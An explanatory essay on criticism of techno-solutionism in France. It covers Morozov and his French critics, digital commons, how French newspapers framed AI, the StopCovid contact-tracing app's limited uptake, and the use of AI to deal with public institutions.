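# Claire Legros's Le Monde journalism on techno-solutionism and the promises of digital technology

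## Who is Claire Legros, and what has she written about digital technology?

Claire Legros is a journalist who writes about digital technology and society for the French daily Le Monde. Much of the debate in that field is about techno-solutionism, the belief that the right technology can solve social and political problems. For example, a town with too few buses might respond to complaints with an app that shows waiting times, which tells passengers how long they will wait but doesn't make the wait shorter. The app may be well made and useful, but it becomes a case of solutionism when the council treats it as the answer and stops asking how many buses to pay for.

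The idea of techno-solutionism is older than the word. In the mid-1960s the American physicist Alvin Weinberg popularised the phrase "technological fix" for a remedy that deals with a social problem through clever engineering, with little or no change in how people behave. "Solutionism", a word the writer Evgeny Morozov did much to spread, refers to a habit of mind, and people mostly use it as a reproach. The word has since reached French foreign-policy research. Pajot (2025) uses it in the title of a study for the Paris institute Ifri, *Le solutionnisme technologique*, and asks in the subtitle whether the problems are real and the solutions false.

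This account covers only one of Legros's signed texts, a supplement on digital commons co-signed with Isabelle Hennebelle, so it is not a survey of Legros's journalism.

### The supplement on digital commons

Digital commons are software, data or knowledge that a community produces, shares and governs together. Wikipedia is a familiar example, since volunteers write it, anyone may copy it, and the editors work out most of the rules through discussion. A free search engine isn't a digital commons, however many people use it, because its users have no say in how it works.

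The idea of the commons began with physical resources. The economist Elinor Ostrom studied how villagers and fishers managed pastures, irrigation channels and fishing grounds that no single person owned, and found that many did it well under rules they made themselves. Le Crosnier's introduction to the commons traces the theory from these local resources to the forms of cooperation that digital technology made possible. Downloading software doesn't deplete it the way overgrazing depletes a pasture. The scarce resource is instead the work of fixing bugs, checking entries and settling disputes, and a digital commons can decay without that work even while its files stay free to all.

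Governments have tried to pin the term down. The French Foreign Ministry (2020) includes these among its conditions for a digital commons:

- People are free to use the resource.
- A free licence covers the source code and the data that users produce. It may also require those who reuse the material to share it on the same terms.
- Users can call on the community and exchange with it. Members differ in how much they contribute but not in status.
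- The name, logo and visual identity are available too.

The last condition matters in practice. If a company publishes its code and keeps the name, users who fall out with the company can copy the program but must start again under a name nobody knows. Control of the name can therefore let the company keep much of the power that the licence appeared to give users.

The French Foreign Ministry also distinguishes "minimal" commons, which can work without active contributions from their users, from "contributory" ones, which depend entirely on those contributions. A published typeface would be minimal, and a collaborative map contributory. A public body that wants to support a commons can more or less pay once for the typeface, but the map needs people who keep contributing.

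Legros and Hennebelle's supplement presents this model of shared production and control as the alternative. In it, Valérie Peugeot argues for commons, while Dorie Bruyas warns of "commons washing". Neither position should be taken as Legros's own. Because the byline is joint, it is also unclear which of the two journalists wrote what.

"Commons washing" is modelled on "greenwashing", the practice of misleadingly presenting a product as good for the environment. Le Crosnier uses it for the attention-seeking and confusing way many people now invoke the commons. The ministry's conditions show why the label "commons" is easy to abuse. An organisation could meet the licence condition, fail to put contributors on an equal footing and still advertise a commons, because outsiders can check a licence in a minute but would find unequal treatment much harder to see.

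Commons address one complaint about techno-solutionism, that the people who must live with a tool have no hand in shaping it. But a commons can itself become a technical substitute for a political decision, unless the community that governs it also has some power over the service behind it. If the passengers in the town with too few buses wrote and ran the app themselves, they would own a better-governed app but wait just as long for a bus.

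Le Monde produced the supplement in partnership with an event and a government agency, so it is weaker evidence of what the newspaper's journalists would have chosen to cover on their own. Readers looking for hard questions about the state's own digital projects would do better to start elsewhere. The partnership does not make the supplement's arguments wrong, and its warning about commons washing is hardly promotional.

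### Artificial intelligence in the French press, 2012 to 2022

For artificial intelligence, there are figures on how unusual a critical or alternative view is in French newspapers. Researchers collected 13,795 articles that nine national newspapers published between January 2012 and June 2022, and asked who had put AI on the agenda and whose way of presenting it had prevailed. Le Monde supplied 2,113 of the articles, about 15%. The business daily Les Échos supplied 4,078, nearly twice as many, and the communist-leaning L'Humanité only 268.

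The researchers used software to cut the articles into short segments and group those whose words tended to occur together, rather than starting with a list of opinions to look for. A group full of "facial recognition", "freedoms" and "regulation", for example, counted as one frame, or way of presenting the subject. They then identified the frames that were unusually common in each year. They used a second program to find the people and organisations named in the articles and map which of them appeared together. They also compared the newspapers' vocabulary.

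Journalists largely followed announcements by politicians and other prominent figures. In 2015 an open letter on autonomous weapons, whose signatories included Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, brought discussion of risk into the coverage. In 2018 President Emmanuel Macron announced a national AI strategy, the mathematician and politician Cédric Villani published a report on AI's consequences for the economy and society, and the number of articles reached a new high.

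From 2016 to 2019, government announcements, AI conferences and financial support for start-ups accounted for 22.55% of the press material. The world economy and the activities of the American and Chinese technology giants made up another 18%. The map of names leans further towards industry and government. Its four main clusters are the big technology companies; the French government and the European Union; the carmakers; and the defence, aerospace and security industries. The one exception is a small group around L'Humanité, the CGT trade union, the Communist Party and the national ethics committee. The researchers concluded that industry and government dominated the discussion. They found no frame devoted to the environmental side of AI or to the barely visible "micro-work", such as labelling images, that goes into building the systems.

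That conclusion is probably right, though the figures overstate the support for it a little. More than half of the articles came from Les Échos, La Tribune and Correspondance économique, which are business titles and can be expected to write about companies. Counting names also treats an article that attacks Google the same as one that reprints its press release. The absence of frames on energy use and micro-work is harder to dismiss. Some articles may well have raised these subjects, but too few, or with too little distinctive vocabulary, to form a group.

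Criticism of AI grew once it was used in particular places. In 2018 Grégoire Allix reported in Le Monde that local authorities from Nice to Valenciennes were adopting surveillance platforms with industry backing and public subsidies, although the law was unclear. In 2019 Nice tested facial recognition at its carnival, and Libération published the views of local opponents who worried less about the trial than about what would follow it. These complaints concerned cameras in the street, and covering them is a different kind of journalism from reporting an eminent scientist's fears for humanity.

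From 2020 the newspapers divided along political lines. Le Monde, Libération, La Croix and L'Humanité shared a vocabulary of facial recognition, civil liberties and regulation, while Les Échos, Le Figaro and La Tribune wrote more about the economy, innovation and national policy. The researchers link the split to the biometric surveillance that several countries introduced during the Covid-19 pandemic and to the French "global security" law of 2021. Parliament had voted to let the police film from drones, but the Constitutional Council struck out those provisions before the law came into force. So a Le Monde journalist who took a sceptical interest in digital technology in those years had like-minded colleagues at the newspaper and counterparts at others on the left and centre-left.

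Critics were no more prominent on social media. The researchers also gathered about 3.6 million posts from X, then called Twitter, and grouped the users by who reposted whom. From 2020 to 2022, the cluster of think tanks, digital specialists and analysts contained 40.14% of users, while the cluster of technology critics and left-leaning accounts contained 1.71%. Another cluster, with 4.36% of users, consisted of far-right accounts and accounts that spread misinformation and conspiracy theories. Its members mostly cited one another, whereas the critics on the left took part in wider conversations. On Facebook, where the sample was 63,213 posts, conspiracy theories made up 9.38% of the material from those years, and cryptocurrencies and automated trading made up 18.11%. Dissent from the official story about AI therefore varied, and much of it had little to do with the arguments in Le Monde.

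These figures are only a rough guide to the work of a journalist who covers digital society. The researchers searched the press for the French phrase "intelligence artificielle" and the English "deep learning", so they did not count articles on online public services, platforms or digital commons that used neither phrase. Their newspaper collection also ends in June 2022, five months before the release of ChatGPT.

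## What do Morozov and French critics say is wrong with techno-solutionism?

Evgeny Morozov, an essayist born in Belarus, made his case against techno-solutionism in *To Save Everything, Click Here* (March 2013). His first book dealt with the hope that Facebook and Google would spread democracy in countries like Iran and China. His second turned to liberal democracies, where technologists and some policymakers saw apps and sensors as a way to tackle obesity, climate change and low voter turnout. Morozov objects to many of these devices even though he expects them to do what their makers promise.

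### How the remedy changes the problem

Morozov borrowed the term "solutionism" from architects and town planners, as he explains in an excerpt from the book in the Canadian magazine Policy Options. They used it as an insult for showy, narrow answers to complicated and disputed questions. A solutionist restates such a question as a well-defined problem that a computer can solve. This settles without debate what the problem is and whether there is one at all, though people may have disagreed about both.

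Morozov uses university teaching as an example. An online course that reaches hundreds of thousands of students is close to a perfect solution if education is the transfer of information. But if education is training in how to use information, as the philosopher Pamela Hieronymi argues, the course solves a different problem from the one universities were working on.

The technological fix then changes what it was meant to repair. The online course company Coursera had students mark each other's work and averaged the grades from five of them. Adam Falk, the president of Williams College in Massachusetts, replied that this was no substitute for a professor's detailed response. Research at Williams had found that personal contact with professors predicted students' intellectual success better than their subject or grades did. A university that switched to the cheaper method would still produce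 graduates and could report that it had solved its problem. Morozov thinks cost-conscious administrators will be tempted, and that slower, more expensive reforms will lose support. However, Falk's evidence comes from one small, wealthy college, and many students have no alternative to an online course.

Some of the "problems" may also be worth keeping. Morozov compares the Berlin underground, which anyone can enter without a ticket, with New York's, where turnstiles make fare-dodging almost impossible. Making a rule impossible to break also prevents people from breaking it in protest, and Morozov argues that people find it harder to question a norm once engineers have built it into the equipment.

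The last step moves responsibility from institutions to individuals. Morozov explained it in a talk that April, recorded in the Carnegie Council's *To Save Everything, Click Here* (2013). A phone that counts steps can tell its owner to walk more, but the owner may walk so little because there is nowhere to go on foot except a mall and a highway. Policymakers like the app because it requires much less work from them than building pavements or restricting junk-food advertising to children. Morozov cites a British think tank that wanted to cut benefits for obese people who didn't exercise, using gym swipe cards as evidence. Tracking also becomes less voluntary once most people accept it. If most drivers accept a sensor in return for cheaper insurance, insurers will suspect the rest of having something to hide.

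Morozov admits that his arguments resemble the ones conservatives have always used against reform: that it will backfire, achieve nothing or endanger what people already have. He says he isn't arguing for inaction. But people could raise the same objections to any reform, including useful ones, so he needs specific examples to support his argument.

### BinCam

Morozov's best-known example is BinCam, a phone that designers in Britain and Germany fitted inside the lid of a kitchen bin to photograph the contents each time the lid closed. In the version he described, freelancers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, judged whether the household had recycled properly. The picture and the verdict then went to Facebook, where households competed for points. Anja Thieme, who led the project, said in The Engineer's *BinCam project encourages students to recycle* that the "naming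 and shaming" was "fun rather than humiliating".

Morozov worried that BinCam would change why people recycle. They used to do it because they thought it was right, and BinCam invited them to do it to beat their friends. Someone who has learned to expect points may walk past litter on the pavement when picking it up earns none. The photographs could also remain after the game ended, and the police might ask Facebook what had been in a bin three weeks earlier.

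In a Wall Street Journal article that year, Morozov separated "good smart" technology from "bad smart". *Good Versus Bad Smart* (Calo, 2013) gives Morozov's example of the good kind, a teapot that shows the state of the electricity grid and leaves its owner to decide when to make tea. The bad kind removes the choice, like a breathalyser that stops a drunk driver from starting the car. According to a critic in HuffPost, Morozov placed BinCam between the two because it informed people but also appealed to "base instincts".

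The designers' own results support part of his argument. *BinCam* (Comber, Thieme and colleagues, 2013) reports a six-week trial of a redesigned version in six student houses in Newcastle. Administrators now tagged the photographs, because the Mechanical Turk workers had been too inaccurate. Seven of the 32 participants never opened the Facebook application, and use peaked in the second week, then declined. One student, who treated the system as a contest, accounted for almost 38% of all activity. He viewed pictures of rubbish 2,124 times, mostly in one sitting, to overtake a rival in another house. The researchers say they studied engagement with the system, not recycling as such.

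Responsibility also shifted to the students, as Morozov said it would. The bin made them feel guilty about wasted food, but none of them had composting facilities or a use for compost. One pointed out that the university didn't provide a compost bin. Individual effort had some effect, since some students cut their portions, but scores on Facebook couldn't give them a way to compost.

There is less support for the fear that points would drive out conscience. Students talked about guilt and wanting to "do it right", while most of them soon lost interest in the points. Their attitudes to recycling were favourable from the start and hardly changed. This suggests that the game didn't interest them enough to weaken their conscience. However, the study was small, used volunteers, had no comparison houses without the bin, and couldn't show what the students did about litter afterwards.

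### Internet-centrism

Morozov asks why such schemes seem plausible, and part of his answer is internet-centrism. He puts "the Internet" in quotation marks to separate the network of cables and software from a mythical force from which people draw lessons. One such lesson is that political parties should do without much hierarchy because Wikipedia does. Europe's pirate parties reasoned more or less like this, and treated hierarchy as a leftover from a time of poor communications. Morozov replies that even if digital tools make a flat organisation easier to run, that doesn't make it the right form for a party. He also finds a contradiction in his opponents, who describe the internet as unstoppable and then campaign to save it.

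Broca (2014), in *Les chausse-trappes de la pensée Internet*, found much of this convincing and funny. According to the review's standfirst, Morozov's criticisms don't escape ideology either. In the review itself, Broca makes the narrower charge that Morozov generalises as freely as the people he attacks. Morozov groups Google, Apple, free-software activists and Wikipedia contributors together as internet-centrists, though they disagree about privacy, copyright and the power of large companies. Bookforum's *There is no such thing as "the Internet"* similarly criticises Morozov for debunking the shallow myths and then lashing out at more careful writers.

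The best reply is that internet-centrism is a way of reasoning, and people who want opposite things can share it. Morozov also says openly that he wrote the book to change the debate, so he isn't hiding his values. This defends the concept but not every use he makes of it. He attacks the law professor Lawrence Lessig, who feared that publishing politicians' links to donors would only breed cynicism and therefore proposed banning private money from election campaigns. Morozov would rather consider limits on transparency. Lessig's answer is better by Morozov's own standard because, as Broca points out, it addresses the cause, while Morozov's addresses the symptom.

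Alexandre Moatti, a French engineer and researcher, objects that Morozov condemns solutionism only when it glorifies the internet. In *Pour une critique raisonnée de la technique et de l'internet*, Moatti (2016) describes an "inverted solutionism" that Morozov overlooks, which blames the internet for every ill. After the terrorist attacks of January 2015, he says, the French government presented the internet as a factory of jihadism, which gave ministers something to talk about and spared them from dealing with deeper causes.

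That is too strong. The excerpt in Policy Options mocks both the idea that the internet "is supposedly destroying our brains" and the idea that it topples dictators. ITIF's *Evgeny Morozov is Not Impressed* (2013), from an American technology-policy institute, notes that Morozov's attack on internet-centrism also applies to detractors such as Nicholas Carr. Even Moatti's example fits the ordinary definition, because the intelligence law that followed the attacks offered a computable answer by letting the French services run algorithms over internet traffic to look for terrorists.

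Moatti's better point is that critics who attack products that don't exist yet make the companies' announcements more believable. Morozov told his 2013 audience that Google's camera-equipped glasses could one day black out the fatty dishes on a menu. Google stopped selling the glasses to the public less than two years later.

### Ellul's technological bluff

Moatti also thinks the idea is old. In *Le Bluff technologique* (1988), the French sociologist and theologian Jacques Ellul wrote that technology was now presented to the public as the only solution to all problems, collective or individual. Moatti says this is Ellul's definition of the bluff, and that it amounts to solutionism before the word existed.

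Morozov's criticism resembles Ellul's, but the two men direct their suspicion differently. Ellul uses the word "bluff", meaning an inflated claim, and so invites people to ask what the claim hides. Morozov asks them to suppose that the claim is true and the device works, and then to look at who chose the problem. Ellul had also argued since the 1950s that "technique", by which he meant every method organised for efficiency, had become a force that followed its own logic. Morozov distrusts talk of any such single force, whether admiring or fearful, and thinks a teapot and a breathalyser need separate judgements. Ellul's approach better explains why the same promises return every decade, but it is less useful to a council deciding whether to buy a particular system.

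### Morozov on artificial intelligence

By 2024 Morozov found AI useful, though he had reservations. His essay "The AI We Deserve", which Boston Review (2024) published with a set of replies, begins with an app he had made for learning languages. He can't program, so ChatGPT wrote the code in less than an afternoon. The app links three AI services, and in fifteen minutes it gave him sixty stories in six languages, with hours of audio. It repeats words he keeps forgetting. He had never used such a powerful tool in more than two decades of language study.

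Morozov thinks the old argument that AI could never work is in crisis. He calls most other critics either "realists", who accept AI as it is and want democratic oversight of it, or "refuseniks", who believe its military origins have permanently tainted it. He says both groups assume that the existing kind of AI is the only possible kind.

Morozov's explanation goes back to the 1950s, when researchers with military and corporate backing began to treat intelligence as the pursuit of a goal. The General Problem Solver, a 1957 program, worked best when the goal was clear and the rules stayed the same. This suited what he calls the "Efficiency Lobby", the companies, government offices and armed forces that wanted faster work and tighter control. The explanation adds a history to his 2013 argument, since a machine that needs a well-defined problem gives institutions a reason to define their problems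 that way.

Morozov contrasts this with an idea from Hans Otto Storm, an American radio engineer and novelist. Storm imagined a Stone Age man strolling with no plan, who notices a stone that could serve as a spearhead and only then thinks of making a spear. Morozov calls this kind of intelligence, in which purposes emerge from what people come across, "ecological reason". He doesn't think a machine can have it, but a machine might help people exercise it. His app began as a hunch about combining two or three tools, and ChatGPT let him test it at once. But the companies treat him as a lone consumer. One of the services costs $99 a month, and none of the companies has a reason to suggest that he reuse a story somebody else has already generated.

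Morozov would instead build public, "solidarity-based" infrastructure on which people could combine their home-made tools and share the results. He also wants research into what technology, and not only language models, could do for human curiosity and imagination. His precedents come from Latin America. In Chile, Project Cybersyn aimed in the early 1970s to give workers the statistics they needed to manage nationalised industries. In Argentina, Oscar Varsavsky used computer simulation to compare different styles of development, so that citizens could see what each would require and choose between them. Morozov says that people in both countries first framed the problem in political terms and then turned to technology.

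Morozov's proposal is more a direction than a plan, since he doesn't say who would run the infrastructure or pay for it. A military coup ended the Chilean experiment before anyone could learn much from it. *Trust Issues in AI* (Schneier and Sanders, 2024), one of the replies, is more practical. It calls for governments and civil society to develop AI models as a public good, accountable to the public. Public ownership alone won't guarantee that accountability, because a ministry that wants to process claims with fewer staff belongs to the Efficiency Lobby as much as any company does.

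The essay bears out Broca's claim from ten years earlier that Morozov had more in common with free-software activists than he admitted. Morozov still considers open-source models too small a remedy by themselves, but shared tools outside the control of large companies are close to what those activists and the defenders of digital commons have always wanted.

### Remedy and poison

Anne Alombert, a philosopher at the University of Paris VIII, takes a darker view of ChatGPT. Her interview, like Broca's, appears in Le Monde's *Pour la démocratie, l'électrochoc des technologies numériques* (28 June 2025), an article by Marion Dupont rather than Legros. Dupont places the debate in a tradition that treats technology as a *pharmakon*, a Greek word for both remedy and poison. Plato worried in the *Phaedrus* that writing might do harm. In the twentieth century, Jacques Derrida and Bernard Stiegler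 developed the idea and insisted that every technical advance also brings a loss.

Stiegler's view that technology is both remedy and poison differs from sorting devices into "good smart" and "bad smart". If he is right, even the teapot has a drawback that neither a better design nor a better owner will remove. The risk is that "remedy and poison" could be said about anything. Dupont calls weighing good and bad effects a commonplace, though still a legitimate one.

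Alombert makes the criticism more specific by asking what each medium lets citizens do. Television reached everyone from the 1960s, but viewers couldn't answer back, and schools kept teaching reading and writing without teaching pupils to analyse a broadcast. The participatory web of blogs and forums let ordinary people publish. Commercial platforms followed in the 2010s. Anybody can post on them, but the company's algorithm decides what others see. Alombert calls these platforms "extremely vertical", despite the companies' talk of community.

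She also fears that chatbots will take decisions away from people. Someone who uses a search engine has to pick keywords, compare sites and decide which to trust. ChatGPT, she says in Le Monde, offers ready-made thinking, and "the user decides nothing for himself". Broca adds that finding information and turning it into an argument are political skills, which citizens may lose if they stop practising them.

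Alombert's claim that language models don't go and look for information was already out of date when it appeared, since ChatGPT could by then search the web and link to what it found. The comparison is also too generous to search engines, because plenty of people click on the first result and look no further. And Morozov made many decisions himself when he built his app, though he knew several languages and had studied for decades, so he could tell a good exercise from a bad one. A pupil who asks for a finished essay is much closer to the user Alombert has in mind. The same chatbot can help Morozov make something and replace the pupil's own thinking, which is roughly what one would expect from Stiegler's tradition.

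Alombert has since co-edited *Penser l'intelligence artificielle* (Alombert, Leveau-Vallier and Loreaux, 2026), a collection of some twenty contributions on what automation does to democracy and culture. Neither she nor Broca blames the technology alone. Broca warns against believing that a network-shaped medium must produce a network-shaped society, which is almost word for word Morozov's complaint about internet-centrism. The researchers Dupont interviewed put more weight on the economic powers that deploy the tools.

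### Régnauld and the right not to digitise

Irénée Régnauld (2026) opens *La sommation technologique* with the Paris AI summit of February 2025, where the American vice-president, J.D. Vance, told Europeans that regulation must not hold AI back. The day before, President Macron had announced €109 billion, most of it private money, for data centres in France. In Régnauld's view, the two governments agree on digitising everything, whatever the consequences, though the press saw a clash between America and Europe. He finds the same outlook in a 2024 speech on AI in the civil service by Gabriel Attal, then prime minister, who used the word "simplification" 24 times. Régnauld suspects that using AI in this way will quietly help to privatise public services.

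Régnauld is impatient with critics who still argue that AI doesn't work. The French are among the world's most active users of generative AI, and it is already changing many jobs. So he wants a critique based on justice and autonomy, which would apply even to a system that performed perfectly. Morozov held much the same position by 2024, but Régnauld emphasises property and class more. He also criticises some on his own side for dreaming of a break with industrial modernity, and others for calling for a halt to AI without challenging the capitalism that finances it.

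Régnauld wants democratic control over the design of technology. Society would reduce the technologies it should do without and give the rest purposes that people have openly debated. Trade unions would have a say at work. Public services and local authorities would examine what people need before buying anything. Infrastructure too important to leave to the market or to authoritarian governments would come under social ownership. He also wants a right not to digitise, and to undo digitisation that has already happened. In public services, this could let a town keep or reopen its in-person counter without having to prove that the website had failed.

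This right is his clearest departure from Morozov, who mostly imagines better tools and says less about doing without them. But a public that controls technology may choose more of it. Régnauld himself mentions Bordeaux, where a green council supports an enormous data centre on the grounds that this is the world people live in. He would probably answer that the council could only accept or reject a project others had designed, and had no part in the decisions that made it seem necessary. That is a fair reply about Bordeaux, but it doesn't settle what should happen if citizens have a say from the beginning and still vote for the data centre.

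## Do the results of digital tools and AI bear out the criticism?

Morozov's argument is hard to test because he objects to many devices even if they work, so an app's success or failure doesn't prove whether he is right. It helps to judge the tool separately from the policy around it, since a policy can be bad even if its tool is good, or sensible but spoiled by a bad tool.

Pajot argues more broadly that solutionism has spread from Silicon Valley into government. Ministers need quick results, and a technical project gives them something to announce and may promise savings. Officials then start with a product and look for a problem to match it. One of Pajot's examples is PredPol, software that was supposed to predict crimes in Los Angeles. The police dropped it in 2020 after doubts about whether it worked and accusations that it discriminated against Black and Latino residents. Another is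 the automated video surveillance that France tested around the 2024 Olympics. The software sometimes mistook homeless people for suspicious packages, and the government was considering a permanent version before the press reported the evaluators' doubts.

Pajot chose these examples to support a thesis, so they can't show how often governments behave like this. The app that France built in the first months of Covid-19 is more fully documented.

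### StopCovid

In spring 2020 epidemiologists at Oxford calculated that the usual way of tracing contacts, which took about three days, was too slow to stop the virus. Hoang (2023), who sat on the scientific council that advised the French government, recalls in *StopCovid ou encore ?* how quickly European governments then settled on a phone app.

StopCovid came out on 2 June 2020. Phones with the app exchanged Bluetooth signals and recorded which other phones had been nearby. People who tested positive received a code with their result and could enter it in the app, which then warned the users they had been near, without naming anyone. At first, a contact had to last 15 minutes to count. The official *Rapport TousAntiCovid* (2023), named after the app's second version, gives the rule as five minutes at less than two metres.

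The government's *Dossier de presse projet StopCovid* reprinted a claim by scientists that the app would trace contacts instantly and anonymously, which traditional methods alone could not do. Cédric O, the minister for digital affairs, wrote in the same press kit that the more people installed the app, the better it would protect them. France turned down the contact-tracing system that Apple and Google announced that April because it wanted a public health tool to remain under public control. According to Hoang, the two companies gave health authorities half an hour's notice of their announcement.

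Critics had objected before the launch. Marie-Laure Denis, the president of the data protection authority (CNIL), warned MPs against the temptation of "technological solutionism". Le Quotidien du Médecin reported that she accepted an app could help as part of a wider strategy, if it was voluntary and temporary and nobody suffered for refusing it. She also pointed out that at least a quarter of the population had no phone that could run it. The national human rights commission (CNCDH) was more hostile. In *Suivi numérique des personnes* (2020), it called the benefit too uncertain to justify the threat to rights, and feared that the state would later use such tools for other purposes.

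The digital rights group La Quadrature du Net called the StopCovid app useless and dangerous. Its *Our Arguments Against the French Contact-Tracing App StopCovid* estimated that at least 60% of people, and probably 80% to 100%, would have to use the app for it to work. In *Le solutionnisme technologique restreint complètement nos imaginaires politiques*, an interview with the online magazine LundiMatin, Tréguer (2020) objected that solutionism severely limits what people can imagine doing through politics. In April 2020, that might have meant debating Bluetooth at length while masks and tests were scarce.

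StopCovid's early results were poor. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Flop de StopCovid* cites health directorate figures showing 2.3 million downloads by 19 August, equal to about 3% of the population. Some 1,500 users had reported a positive test, and the app had sent 72 alerts. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *StopCovid est mort, vive TousAntiCovid* reports that by the time the government replaced the app in October, it had just under 2.8 million downloads and had alerted about 800 people. President Macron said it "didn't work", a remark an MP repeated to ministers in the Assemblée nationale question *Applications numériques de lutte contre la covid-19*.

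The second version, TousAntiCovid, did better. It added news about the epidemic, and during the autumn lockdown people could use it to fill in the certificate they needed to leave home. The government told the Assemblée nationale that between 2 June and 22 December the two versions together had 11.7 million registrations, 64,000 reported positive tests and more than 30,000 alerts. The ratio of alerts to positive tests rose from one for every 20 in August to nearly one for every two by December.

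Much of the difference comes from uptake, because an alert is possible only if both people have the app. If 3% of the population uses it and mixes evenly with everyone else, it covers 3% of 3% of encounters, or fewer than one in a thousand. At 17%, roughly the share registered by December, it covers about three in a hundred. La Quadrature du Net was right that too few people would install StopCovid, but there is no threshold below which such an app is useless.

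Hoang's claim that no country's tracing app reached enough people to break chains of transmission is probably too pessimistic. In *The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 app*, Wymant and colleagues (2021) estimated that the app for England and Wales prevented between 280,000 and 600,000 infections by the end of 2020. About 28% of the population used it regularly, and it ran on the Apple and Google system that France had refused. The estimate is uncertain, as its wide range shows, and some of the researchers had advised on the app. Still, the finding makes it hard to argue that a tracing app could never have worked.

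#### What happened after the alert

A warning works only if the person who receives it stays at home. Hoang suspects that few people wanted to tell others they might have infected them, and that few of those who received an alert were prepared to isolate. The telephone tracers had the same difficulty. Ronai and Hoang (2023), in *Synthèse du numéro*, report that the health insurance system employed an average of 6,000 full-time staff on this work and reached more than 90% of cases and contacts within 24 hours. Yet the Cour des comptes, the public auditor, called the effectiveness of the whole operation uncertain in *Tracer les contacts des personnes contaminées par la Covid 19* (2022). The limited evidence it had suggested that people only partly followed the instructions.

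The auditors also found that text messages asking people to declare their contacts online produced fewer names than telephone calls. In the first half of 2022, nearly 90% of people who tested positive declared no contacts.

A project called COVISAN put more effort into isolation. Its teams went to people's homes, tested the family and offered help to anyone who agreed to isolate. It tested and supported more than 100,000 people. An independent review called it regrettable that the authorities hadn't used the project more widely, but acknowledged that the method was expensive. Nobody seems to have compared it properly with telephone tracing, so its advantage is plausible but unproven.

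StopCovid therefore failed as a tool in 2020 because too few people used it, and the policy had a separate weakness that a better app would not have fixed. Pajot similarly judges that the technology was less at fault than the hopes people placed in it. He also thinks those hopes led to questionable uses of money and staff while hospitals were under strain. That complaint is weak for the app itself. According to an estimate he cites from the anti-corruption group Anticor, it had cost about €7 million by January 2021, which is very little compared with the wages of 6,000 tracers.

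Valérie Peugeot, who argued for commons in Legros's supplement and was a CNIL commissioner during the pandemic, gives a more favourable verdict. Ronai and Hoang quote her as saying that France had shown it could use digital tools in an emergency without giving in to techno-solutionism. She was judging whether data protection law had coped, and she credits the CNIL, her own institution, with keeping exceptions small and temporary and with approving research on health data in record time. Her verdict is compatible with StopCovid's failure, because the authorities used many other tools. Hospitals and crisis units, for instance, ran much of their response on Excel, which they turned to when official systems couldn't keep up.

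Two of the critics' worries proved reasonable. In 2021 the app began to store the health pass that people had to show in cafés and on long-distance trains. Nobody had to install the app, because paper passes were also valid, but storing the pass was a new purpose of the kind the human rights commission had feared. The government was also slow to account for the app's results. The computer scientist Cortier (2021) noted that the decree creating StopCovid had required a report by 30 January 2021, and that the government deleted the deadline two weeks after missing it.

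### Online public services

Using StopCovid was optional, but people in France have much less choice about declaring income, claiming benefits or renewing a residence permit, and the state has moved most of these procedures online. The statistics office Insee estimated that in 2021, 15% of people aged 15 or over either didn't use the internet or lacked the basic skills to do so. About a third of adults gave up on an online administrative procedure that year, though some of them could still continue by telephone or at a counter.

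Whether that second route exists depends on policy. In 2022 the Défenseur des droits, the French ombudsman, warned that public services were passing their own work to users, and asked the services to always keep an alternative to the website. In June that year the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, ruled that the government could require foreigners to apply for residence permits online, but only if there was another way for people who couldn't manage it. The court struck down the rules because they provided no alternative. Online forms save many people a journey and a queue, and the damage comes mainly from closing the counter at the same time.

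More recently, people have begun to use AI to deal with these institutions. In Hors Série's *Une intelligence artificielle au service des dominés ?* (2026), the journalist Selim Derkaoui describes a care assistant he calls Mélanie, who had a stroke at the hospital where she worked. She wanted the authorities to recognise the stroke as work-related, but her employer contested this. Her son suggested asking an AI, which set out the legal principle, whom to contact and in what order, and how to describe the facts to the health insurance office. Her union then checked the result.

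Another woman, Samia, used AI to prepare a detailed case for extending her sick leave, and says her doctor took her more seriously. Larbi, an older man, used it to look for an employment lawyer. He says he could quickly "imitate the language of the powerful" without mastering ever more complicated digital tools. Derkaoui calls AI a digital crutch and doesn't present it as a solution to bad working conditions or understaffed services. He thinks many intellectuals who criticise it have never needed this kind of help.

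That is a fair criticism, and Morozov's experience with his own language app gives it some support, since it led him to a more favorable view of AI. But the article includes only a handful of testimonies from people who found AI useful. It doesn't report how many others received wrong advice, or whether Mélanie won her case.

It is also doubtful that AI is repairing damage done by digitisation here. Mélanie's problem was with an employer and Samia's with a sceptical doctor, and both could have had the same trouble when forms were on paper. Only Larbi's complaint is really about digital tools. AI gave all three fluency in official language. Educated people have always had that fluency, and online forms neither created nor removed it.

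For people who can't use the internet at all, a chatbot is one more thing they need help with. Mélanie had her son to help her. Ministries might also treat chatbots as a reason to keep service counters closed, and the 15% would then be worse off because AI had helped everybody else.

### The cost of refusing a useful tool

A defender of technology could accept all this and reply that the critics have picked easy targets. Pajot himself says the vaccine was the innovation that really pushed Covid-19 back. A vaccine is a technological fix in Weinberg's sense, since it protects people without requiring them to live differently. Pajot also praises AlphaFold, the DeepMind program that predicts protein structures, and AI has since solved mathematical problems that were open for decades. When everybody agrees on what would count as a solution, restating the problem for a computer doesn't distort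 it. Rejecting the tool in such cases also harms people, though they are harder to see than those a bad tool has hurt.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) complain that people who defend existing institutions can end up blocking progress. Their examples are resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are safer than human drivers, and bans on legal advice from AI. Such a ban might have protected Mélanie from a mistake, but it would also have left her, after two strokes, to work out by herself where to start.

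Kapoor and colleagues also reject the belief that powerful AI will remove every obstacle. They think the speed at which people and organisations change will limit AI's effects more than its abilities will. For example, AI may find new drugs faster, but clinical trials still take years. Critics of the AI industry often stop at pointing out such limits, but Kapoor and colleagues also want to ask whether safe trials could be quicker. The same approach to StopCovid would have meant asking in April 2020 what would make people isolate, and funding that alongside the app.

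The essay announces a new research organisation and mostly sets out a position, but it includes one result that limits the case for AI. It argues that AI has improved rapidly on tasks whose answers are easy to check, and that the gap between these and open-ended tasks is widening. When the researchers had leading AI agents carry out open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers. Running a benefits office is open-ended in another way, because citizens disagree about what a good result would be. Better models can't settle that disagreement, even if they close the gap in research.

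Critics who don't engage with AI also give up influence over it. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote that the left had "completely abdicated" its role in discussing humanity's long-term future. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* took up his remark in February 2026 and largely endorsed it. Achiam works for a company that would like its critics to be more welcoming. His charge is also unfair to Régnauld, who wants unions and local councils to help decide what AI is for. But it reasonably describes people who still say that AI doesn't work. A union that believes this has no reason to ask for a say in how an employer uses AI.
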